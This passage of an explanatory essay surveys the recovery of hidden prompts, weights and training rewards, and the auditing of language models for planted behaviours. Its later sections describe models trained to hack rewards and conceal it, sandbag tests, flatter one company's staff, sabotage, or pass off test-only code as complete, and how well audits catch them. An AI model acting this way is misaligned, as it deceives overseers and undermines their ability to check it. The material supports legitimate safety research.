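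Outputs cannot reveal an instruction that has not affected them. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a prompt that tells a model to act as a historian, but to become a technology forecaster if the user types CHANGE. Someone who sees only the historian's answers cannot find the second half of the prompt. Their method may also fail to recover the exact wording of any examples in a prompt.

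An observer with access to the same model can check a guessed prompt by running it. But Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PTP* that many prompts can produce similar responses. A match therefore shows that the guessed prompt has the right effect, which is enough to copy an application, but not that the developer wrote those words. Enigma codebreakers could be more confident, because a wrong setting would not have turned a whole message into readable German.

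### Checking a random seed

When a language model chooses tokens at random, the randomness usually comes from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence of apparently random numbers, so someone who has the model's weights and knows the seed can repeat the choices and check whether a provider ran the model as it said.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) studies this for a common way of choosing tokens. The system adds a random number to each token's logit and chooses the token with the highest total. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 5 and "Lyon" has 4, and the seed gives them the random numbers 0.2 and 1.5. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the system chooses "Lyon". A verifier who reruns the model with the same seed should get "Lyon" too. If the provider returned "Paris", its token's total is 0.3 below the highest.

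In their experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Most of the rest differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of addition. Rounding can change which token is chosen when two tokens have almost equal scores, and one changed token can change the rest of the answer. In an experiment cited by Karvonen and colleagues, a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input, even though the system always chose the most likely token.

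The verifier allows for this by averaging the shortfalls over many tokens. Rounding produces few and mostly small shortfalls, while a wrong model or setting produces more and larger ones. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to tell almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, whether a provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or a slight increase in the randomness of token choices.

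A verifier need not allow for rounding if it uses the same software and type of chip as the provider. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that every output and every logit matched exactly across 10,000 such runs. Between two types of chip, the logits differed by about one part in ten million. With matching software and chips, a single wrong token would be enough to reject a provider's claim, as a single contradiction was for the bombe.

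The seed in these tests is not secret, so the verifier has only one candidate to check. Finding an unknown seed would be harder, because neighbouring seeds give unrelated random numbers and a near miss looks no better than any other wrong guess. Predictable text would not help, because nearly every seed would produce it.

Seed checks can detect honest mistakes as well as fraud. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a fault in its service had sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and had gone unnoticed for weeks. The checks reveal no weights, because the verifier must already have them. Customers can run the checks on open models, but checking a closed model would require an auditor with access to the weights.

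### Private changes to a public model

Developers often build a private model on a public one. An adversary who knows which public model they used starts with most of the weights and has to find only the changes.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues studied a simple case in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021). Hasan and Vassilev describe the setting as a public encoder with a private classification layer. The encoder turns a text into a hidden vector h, and the private layer uses it to score a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative". If the developer left the encoder unchanged, the adversary can calculate h for any text. Each score s for a label then gives a linear equation,

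s = w·h + b,

in which only the private weights w and b are unknown. If h has 768 numbers, there are 769 unknowns for each label, and exact scores for 769 sufficiently varied texts determine them. The same texts serve for all the labels.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that a small number of ordinary inputs was enough to make a very close copy of a model, so a provider could not distinguish the queries from normal use. This is close to a working known-plaintext attack. It also avoids a problem researchers had with OpenAI's models, whose last layers they could recover only up to a change of basis because they did not know the hidden state h.

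If the developer has also adjusted the encoder, the adversary can only approximate h, so the equations are no longer exact. For that case, the researchers combined the equations with ordinary copying of the model's behaviour. Without extra queries, this gave a better copy than ordinary copying alone.

Knowing the starting point also matters when one model is trained on another's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers, and it also began to prefer owls. This happened even after they removed all references to the trait from the data. They did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.

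A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose a public model computes a + bx, with a = 1 and b = 1, and the teacher is the same except that b is 1.3. At x = 1 the public model gives 2 and the teacher gives 2.3. A student that starts from the public weights and takes one small training step towards 2.3 might end up with a = 1.1 and b = 1.1. At x = 3, which was not in its training data, the student's output rises from 4 to 4.4, closer to the teacher's 4.9.

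Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the student and teacher started from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. If they started from different weights, the same adjustment can affect behaviour differently, so the student may not acquire the trait.

The student in the example has not recovered the teacher's weights, which are 1 and 1.3. Someone who read the lists of numbers would not learn that the teacher preferred owls, either. To discover that preference, they would have to train a student from the right base model and then think to ask it about animals.

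### Transforms that hide inputs

A company that hosts a model can normally read its customers' prompts. One proposed protection has the customer's computer apply a secret transform, which turns the prompt into altered numbers that the hosted model can still use. The comparison with a cipher is almost literal here, since the prompt is the plaintext and the altered numbers are the ciphertext.

Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, found that an adversary who could run this kind of transform on chosen inputs recovered all the text it was supposed to hide. They did not establish whether an adversary who saw only ordinary traffic could do the same.

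Their transform has no key, but they describe an earlier design that gives each user one. In tests of that design, an attack failed completely with the wrong key and succeeded completely with the right one. Such a key comes from a finite list, as an Enigma setting did, but a designer can make the list too long to search.

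## Does behaviour determine the reward behind it?

Observing everything an agent does is generally not enough to determine which reward its developers trained it on, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour, just as many sets of weights compute the same function. Unlike equivalent weights, which are interchangeable for nearly every purpose, two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one setting can lead to very different behaviour in another.

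### Inferring a reward from a policy

Researchers usually study this problem in a simplified setting. At each step, an agent in some state chooses an action, moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and earns a reward. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, or the probability of each action. The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of these discounted rewards.

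Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy for a given reward, and inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a policy to the reward. Most researchers in the field want to help developers, because good rewards are hard to write by hand. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) gives the example of training a language model always to speak politely.

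The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition as follows. For every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward for each state, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the discounted total the agent collects from each state onwards. The matrices P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving to each next state under the policy and under action a. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the policy's choice leads to at least as good a future as any other action.

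A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and so does any other constant. If every state gives a reward of 3 and γ is 0.9, the agent's discounted total is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 whatever it does. In a task that can end, the constant has to be zero, because an agent that received 3 at every step would do best never to finish. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. This rule excludes constant rewards, but the behaviour itself gives no reason to prefer the reward the rule selects.

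Other rewards also fit the behaviour but explain little about it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if an agent always takes the same action in a given state, an observer can assign that action any positive reward, such as 1, and every other action zero. A reward built this way only lists what the agent does.

### Shaping a reward without changing behaviour

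Even two informative rewards can be impossible to tell apart. Imagine a corridor with two squares, A and B, followed by a goal where the task ends. The agent starts in A, can turn back from B, and earns 10 for reaching the goal. Now give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0 for A, 5 for B and 0 for the goal, the rewards become:

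| Step | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B → goal | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |
| B → A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |

The original reward gives 10 on reaching the goal and nothing before that, while the new one gives 4.5 on the first step and 5 on the second. The discounted total from A is the same, since 0 + 0.9 × 10 and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 both equal 9. From B, an agent that goes straight to the goal collects 10 under the original reward and 5 under the new one. If it first turns back to A, it collects 8.1 and 3.1 respectively. Turning back lowers the total by 1.9 under either reward, so the best behaviour is the same.

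This works for any potentials that are zero where the task ends. Arriving in a state adds its discounted potential to the total, and leaving subtracts the same amount. Only the starting state's potential remains, which the agent cannot change.

Developers use this technique, called potential shaping, to give a learning agent earlier feedback. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures to bonuses that do not have this form. Suppose the agent in the corridor received 4.5 for each step from A to B but lost nothing for turning back. From B, it could then walk back and forth forever for a discounted total of about 21, more than the 10 it would get by finishing. Similarly, in 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist a bonus for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles.

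Ng and colleagues also proved that shaping a reward and multiplying it by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour when nothing more is known about the environment. Within one known environment, many other changes to the reward can preserve optimal behaviour.

### Observing behaviour under different conditions

An agent that always takes the best action shows which action is best but not by how much. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more, provided it makes worse mistakes less often. Cao and colleagues study agents that maximise reward plus a bonus, weighted by a number λ, for keeping their choices varied. Such an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the action's long-run value. If λ is 1 and the agent has two actions, choosing one of them 73% of the time means its value is 1 higher than the other's,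 and choosing it 88% of the time means its value is 2 higher.

Even so, a single policy does not determine the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

produces the observed policy π. The sum runs over the possible next states, and T gives their probabilities. No reward outside this family produces the policy. With 100 states and four actions, an observer has 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 100, one for each state, are free. An observer cannot tell whether the agent likes an action for what it pays now or for where it leads.

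An observer could in principle find out which of the two rewards is real by watching a second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor. In the corridor, an agent that turns back from B loses 1.9 under both rewards when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.5, and leaving aside the bonus for varied choices, it loses 7.5 under the original reward but 6.5 under the shaped one, so the second agent would turn back slightly more often under the shaped reward.

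Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two such agents determines the reward up to an added constant if their discount factors or their environments differ in the right way. For environments, this usually means that the agents' actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways. The observer must know the exact probability of every action in every state, as well as λ, both discount factors and how both environments work. If the two agents' situations are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. If no reward fits both agents, the observer learns that at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

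Restrictions on the reward can sometimes replace a second agent. For example, if the reward depends on the state but not the action, one environment can be enough, though some environments are not.

### Choosing the environments

A codebreaker who can choose plaintexts has more power than one who only knows them. Similarly, someone trying to infer an agent's reward can learn more if they can choose its environment. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can change an agent's environment and watch it adapt.

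They separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first arises because, in their setting, adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number never changes the optimal behaviour in any environment. They regard this as a choice of units, like measuring in dollars or cents, so they treat the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 as the same. The second comes from seeing too few situations. In one of their mazes, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on some of the paths. A maze with different walls can show whether y matters, and another can show how far the agent will walk to x before it settles for y.

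An experimenter who can decide what every action does needs very few experiments to find the rewards. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, so that each experiment halves the number of candidates. For each remaining state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. If the agent would rather stay than take an even gamble, the state's reward is more than halfway between the worst and best states' rewards, and the next gamble can offer better odds of the best state. The experimenter can run this search for all the states at once. With 100 states, about 20 experiments are enough to find every reward to within 1% of the range.

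This is the same halving that finds a secret threshold with ten well-chosen queries, and it also depends on the target responding reliably. The agent must behave optimally in every environment and keep the same reward throughout. Its reward must also vary between outcomes, because under a constant reward every behaviour is optimal, including that of an agent with a real goal.

Amin and Singh also tested a weaker experimenter, who could only put up walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error was about 0.27 when a program chose each maze based on earlier results, and 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The program needed only 16 mazes to match the random method's final result.

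These results do not carry over directly to a trained language model. The agent in the maze works out a new optimal policy each time the walls move, but a language model's weights stay fixed after training. A new prompt therefore reveals more of the one policy that training produced, but not what policy the same reward would have produced under different conditions. Finding that out would require training the model again with the hidden reward, which only the developer can do.

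### When the ambiguity matters

Whether an observer needs the exact reward depends on what they want it for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a precise test. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. They worked out what different kinds of data leave open, even with an unlimited supply:

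| Data | What can still vary |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Action probabilities of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often | Shaping, and how reward is divided among chance outcomes |
| Noisy human comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potentials for all starting states, and rewards for steps that can never be reached |
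| Noisy human comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Only rewards for impossible steps |

Noise in a person's choices also helps to identify the reward. Someone who always prefers the better of two runs reveals only their order, but if they err more often when the runs are close in reward, their error rate also reveals how far apart the runs are. Estimating that gap requires knowing exactly how the errors arise and seeing each comparison many times. The last two rows also describe data that a developer may hold, but an outsider normally sees only the resulting behaviour, which is consistent with more possible rewards.

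Most of this ambiguity is harmless to an adversary who wants a policy that does well in the same environment, because any reward that makes the same actions optimal is sufficient. The ambiguity matters much more to someone who wants to predict behaviour in a new environment.

Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward of 4 for either outcome and a reward of 8 for X and 0 for Y both average 4, so they produce the same behaviour. If the environment changes so the action always leads to Y, the action is still worth 4 under the first reward but 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the effects of actions differ between the old and new environments, behaviour in the old one places essentially no limit on what the inferred reward implies in the new one. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to. If rewards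 depend only on the current state and action, this ambiguity disappears, though shaping can still create others.

Rewards that explain an expert's behaviour equally well may lead to different policies in other settings. This remains a practical problem, and it is the starting point of *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025).

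### Agents that may not be rational

All these results assume the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions, whether perfectly or with a known kind of error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the mapping from rewards to policies a planner, and ask whether an observer who knows a person's complete policy can work out both the planner and the reward.

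Any reward fits if the planner can be anything. Take an agent in the corridor that always walks to the goal:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best actions | 10 for reaching the goal |
| Chooses the worst actions | −10 for reaching the goal |
| Looks only one step ahead | 1 for each step towards the goal, 0 for other steps |
| Follows a fixed list of actions and ignores the reward | 0 for everything |

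Changing the walls cannot separate the first two explanations, because in every maze an agent that wants to reach the goal and plans perfectly will act exactly like one that wants to avoid it and plans as badly as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann add that acting on the wrong explanation can lead to a large loss. For any policy an assistant follows on the person's behalf, the loss under some reward that fits the evidence is at least half the greatest possible loss.

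Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simplicity does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. Any explanation that fits must generate the person's policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy. Each of the last two explanations in the table is the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is hardly longer than the policy. The second explanation adds only a few lines to the first, to reverse both the planner and the reward.

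A sensible account of a real person, by contrast, has to describe their biases in detail. In one experiment the paper discusses, people offered different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to include many such facts and specify which of them count as mistakes, so the simplest explanations are likely to be useless.

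This last step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative arguments, because precisely defining a sensible explanation would itself solve much of the problem. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation takes a single character. They reply that any reasonable language can reverse a sign or pick the largest of several numbers in a short program, which is enough for the argument about the useless explanations. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

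One objection is that people infer one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational. They say these "normative assumptions" do not come from observing behaviour alone, and they see building them into machines as the way forward. Another possibility is to treat biases as a sensible use of limited thinking time. They consider this extremely difficult in practice, and it also assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution. They are more hopeful about a method that starts by assuming nearly rational behaviour and then adjusts the planner to fit the data.

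Any such method still needs a model of how people act, but in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider the link between human preferences and behaviour too complex for any simple model to capture fully.

The argument is weaker for trained models than for people. Developers use training methods that raise the reward, so an observer can rule out that a model is trying to minimise it. But knowing the method doesn't establish how well training succeeded. If a model flatters its users, the reward may have favoured flattery, or training may have failed to remove a habit that the reward penalised. The model's behaviour alone may not show which.

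### Reading a reward from two sets of probabilities

For language models, one common method of training makes the link between reward and behaviour unusually simple. The developer starts with a reference model, π_ref, and trains a new model, π, to give responses that score highly without moving too far from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as the average reward r(x,y) for a response y to a prompt x, minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the average of

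log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

over the new model's responses. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The number β sets its strength.

At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. What the move gains in reward it must lose in penalty. It follows that r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] has the same value for every response to a given prompt. Solving for π gives

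π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

In the words of *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the reward "can be recovered from the optimal policy". Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β is 0.1:

| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | 0.1 × log of ratio |
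|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.069 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 | −0.069 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 | −0.011 |

The first response earned 0.139 more reward than the second. The third earned less than the first but is still the most likely after training, because the reference model already gave it the highest probability. Ranking the rewards by the new model's probabilities alone would therefore have given the wrong order.

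The unknown term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when an observer compares two responses to the same prompt, but not when the prompts differ. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward for every response to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the developer's reward was generally higher for answers about cooking than for answers about law. Cao and colleagues found the same ambiguity, with one free number for each state, but it is simpler here because each response ends the task and there are no future rewards to account for.

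Developers usually keep β secret too. If β is 0.2 rather than 0.1, every difference in reward is twice as large. Without β, an observer can rank the responses to a prompt by reward and compare the sizes of the gaps between them, but cannot measure those gaps in the reward's own units.

The calculation needs the probabilities that both models assign to complete responses. Commercial services rarely show these for even one model, and they are hard to estimate from the text a model produces, because a long response may never appear twice. Developers of open models sometimes publish both an early version and a finished one, but the early version may not be the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues describe a usual procedure in which developers first train the model on examples of good answers, then apply the reward. If an observer compares the finished model with one from before the first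 stage, the ratios reflect both stages.

The formula also holds only if training has reached its optimum. If the developer had stopped when the first response had a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.25, the formula would give a difference of 0.059, less than half the true difference. Real training adjusts a limited network on a limited set of prompts, so some response probabilities may be close to optimal while others have hardly changed.

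The result would not reveal such an error. For any two models that give every response some probability, the formula produces a reward under which the second model is exactly optimal, even if nobody used a reward to train it. Rafailov and colleagues use this property to train a model directly on human preferences, without first building a separate reward model. An adversary, however, cannot rule out a wrong answer by finding a contradiction, as codebreakers could with a wrong Enigma setting. The adversary could instead test whether the recovered reward predicts which responses the developer's human judges preferred, but outsiders seldom have those judgements.

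## How well have hidden training objectives been recovered in experiments?

When only one number in a training objective was unknown, researchers have recovered it almost exactly. For language models, they have built rewards that predict fairly well which answers a model's training favoured, but none of the rewards described here exactly matched the original.

### One number in a known formula

In *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, Wang and Gong (2018) worked out a single number from finished models: λ, the strength of the penalty that a developer adds to the loss. The slopes of the loss and the weighted penalty cancel at the end of training, so each weight gives one equation for λ.

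Suppose a model predicts y = wx, and its training data consist of two points, (1, 3) and (2, 6). The developer chooses w to minimise

(3 − w)² + (6 − 2w)² + λw².

Without the penalty, training would give w = 3, which fits both points perfectly. The finished model has w = 2.5, so the penalty must have pulled it down. At 2.5 the slope of the first two terms is −5 and the slope of w² is 5, so the total slope, −5 + 5λ, is zero only if λ = 1.

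A model with 500 weights gives 500 equations for the same unknown. Training usually stops just short of the minimum, so the equations are slightly inconsistent, and Wang and Gong take the value that best fits them all. For several kinds of regression, their estimates were within 0.01% of the true value. They also tested rounding the weights as a defence, but for LASSO, a common method, the error stayed below about 0.1% even with weights rounded to one decimal place.

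The spare equations also let an adversary check whether they assumed the right kind of penalty. If they didn't, no single value of λ would normally satisfy all the equations. The formula that computes a reward from two language models' probabilities allows no such check, because it fits any pair of models.

However, the adversary needs the training data, the form of the objective, and either the weights or a way to extract them. Wang and Gong considered customers who upload their own data to a training service. Such a customer could let the service choose λ using a small sample, recover λ, and then train on all the data without paying for the search again. An outsider studying a commercial language model has neither the data nor the weights.

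### Rebuilding a reward from a model's answers

Experimenters can judge a reconstructed reward only if they know the real one, so they first train a model on a reward they have chosen. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, Pythia 70M and 410M, on a reward for avoiding toxic text. Their reconstructed reward is a weighted sum of the numbers the original model uses to represent a text. They adjusted the weights until non-toxic text scored clearly higher than toxic text.

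The rebuilt rewards classified new sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, compared with 50% for guessing. This was slightly better than the real reward's accuracy. An exact copy would have made the same mistakes as the original, so accuracy does not measure how close the copy is.

The test setup may also explain some of the accuracy. The 1,500 training sentences came from a collection that people had already labelled, half toxic and half not, and served as perfect demonstrations of what the reward discouraged and encouraged. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model would first have to guess that its reward had something to do with toxicity.

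Several different rewards also worked about equally well. Joselowitz and colleagues compared 60 versions of the reward from successive stages of fitting. Among eight that classified text well, some gave harmless text high scores, while others mainly gave toxic text low ones. They see this variety as an advantage, because a developer could pick the version that suits a task. But it also means that nobody can tell from good predictions alone which reward a developer used.

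Training a new model on the rebuilt reward is a stricter test. With the smaller model, the chance of a toxic reply fell from 12.4% to 6.7% under the real reward and 6.2% under the rebuilt one. The larger model provides weaker evidence because its rate fell only slightly under either reward, from 23.7% to 22.2% under the real one and 22.3% under the rebuilt one.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared rebuilt rewards directly with the originals. They used versions of Llama 2 7B tuned on five known rewards, and worked only from the model's answers before and after tuning. The probability-ratio formula needs each answer's probability under both models, but samples can be enough to estimate the ratio. Suppose the tuned model is twice as likely as the original to give a certain answer. Someone who sees that answer without knowing its source should put the odds at two to one that the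 tuned model wrote it. A network that learns to estimate these odds accurately has learned the ratio, and so the reward that would explain it.

Beigi and colleagues trained a network to pick the tuned model's answer out of a group of five. The rebuilt and original rewards ranked answers similarly, with a correlation between 0.81 and 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The two rewards agreed on which of two answers was better in 84% to 88% of cases. More samples would probably not have removed the remaining disagreement, since results improved little beyond 50,000 pairs of answers.

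Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the rebuilt rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new models' answers to those of the original tuned models in 46% to 49% of comparisons (50% would mean no preference). However, a simpler method did slightly better by training a model to prefer the tuned model's answers to the untuned model's, without building a separate reward. Similar behaviour is therefore evidence that the copy is good, but not that the original reward was found. The researchers want a reward that explains how tuning changed the model. They accept that several may do so, and they do not claim to have found the original.

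### Keeping several rewards in play

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a range of plausible rewards instead of choosing one. They begin with no view about which features of a text matter. They then compare a model's answers before and after tuning and give more weight to rewards that score the tuned model's answers higher, which narrows the range with each new batch.

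In a test on helpfulness, the rebuilt reward scored the tuned model's answer above the untuned model's 72.5% of the time for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 72.9% of the time for one with 8 billion. Toxicity was easier to detect. In the toxicity experiments, the researchers also trained new models on the average of the plausible rewards.

After the first of five batches, many rewards were still plausible, and a model trained on their average learned to exploit its flaws, avoiding toxic words by wandering off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Models trained on rewards from later batches did not do this, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real reward. A reward can therefore fit the observed answers and still favour very different behaviour when a new model is trained on it.

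A narrow range of plausible rewards can still exclude the real one. Bou and colleagues considered only weighted sums of fixed text features, but the real toxicity reward came from a separate neural network. More data can narrow the range around the best reward of the assumed kind even if the real reward is of another kind.

### Summarising people's choices as principles

Developers often build a reward from people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried to summarise such choices as a short list of principles. A language model suggests rules that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". Their method then merges similar rules, tests how well each one predicts the choices and keeps the best. It needs the developer's preference data, which an outsider seldom has.

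The researchers first made small datasets from three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. The lists of principles often matched these rules closely.

Real preferences were harder to test because a language model already agreed with most of them without being given any principles. Nearly any judge would have made the same choices, so they were a poor test, just as predictable outputs reveal little about weights. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice in a collection of 648. They drew principles from half of the reversed choices and tested the model on the other half. The model agreed with 34% of the test choices without the principles and 61% with them.

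Principles that predict people's choices well are not necessarily the ones people used. Some of the lists included a preference for wordy or repetitive answers, which few people would have followed deliberately. Findeis and colleagues point out that a principle may only be correlated with the choices, and that different lists may explain them equally well. The correlation can still be useful to a developer checking the data, because a model trained on those choices could learn to be wordy even if nobody meant to reward wordiness.

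### Auditing models for planted behaviours

All these methods give the investigator a strong hint about what to look for. Beigi and colleagues can trace a known flaw, such as padding answers to make them longer, to parts of the rebuilt reward, but they first need 100 to 500 examples of the flaw. Auditors often start without knowing whether a model has a flaw, or which one.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The experiment shows that an audit can find a concealed objective, but four attempts are too few to show how often audits succeed, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. One failure is also too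 few to show how much any particular kind of access matters.

Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators tried to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. They could not do so only by sending queries and reading the outputs.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of human auditors, who cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. The researchers trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models.

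The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of every attempt. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten was right. The average success rates included:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text continuation | The model continues a text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Simulated users | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
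| Forced openings | The agent writes the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Earlier test conversations | The agent reads transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's outputs, but they depended on a second language model to write many varied prompts. Without it, they did no better than ordinary chat. They also require more control than a chatbot normally gives its users, who cannot make the chatbot write the user's side of the conversation or continue a text outside the chat format. Ordinary chat is closest to what an outsider can do, and it failed in almost two-thirds of attempts.

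The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed a behaviour. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. For this group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

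Honesty steering did badly partly because of how the researchers had built it. With a different version, from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), an agent found the hidden behaviour in 83% to 91% of attempts on models trained on documents, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. Access to a model's internals can therefore help a great deal, although this result does not cover the harder models trained on example conversations.

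Audits have also done well when models made less effort to hide. An agent described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a person working with an auditing agent. Together they identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide the sabotage, and they did not accuse either of two harmless models.

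A successful audit shows what a model tends to do but does not identify the reward behind it. In AuditBench, the researchers planted the behaviours by training models on examples and documents, so there was no original reward for the agent to find. They also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually during ordinary training.

### Objectives that agree on familiar inputs

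Ordinary conversations often don't reveal which of two objectives a model has. Suppose one model aims to give true answers, and another aims to give answers that its users will believe. When users know the right answer, both models give it. An observer could not tell the models apart from even a million such conversations, but might be able to by asking a few questions that users commonly get wrong.

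In one of the AuditBench behaviours, the model gives only positive feedback to anyone who seems to be an Anthropic researcher and treats everyone else normally. If one user in 100,000 mentions working there, a log of 100,000 conversations has about a 37% chance of containing no example. Even if the log contained one, it might not stand out, because a normal model also praises good work.

Someone who can choose the inputs could easily test for this behaviour by sending the same draft twice, once as a researcher at Anthropic and once as somebody else, but thinking of the test is hard. The agent rarely thought of it with chat alone. When the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tried claiming to work for different companies. With these simulated users, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the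 model and 14 of 16 on another.

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with the right one. In one case, a model's hidden behaviour was to write code that worked only for the test cases and present it as a complete solution. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The bombe at Bletchley Park could work through a complete list of rotor positions, but auditors have no such list of the objectives a model might have.

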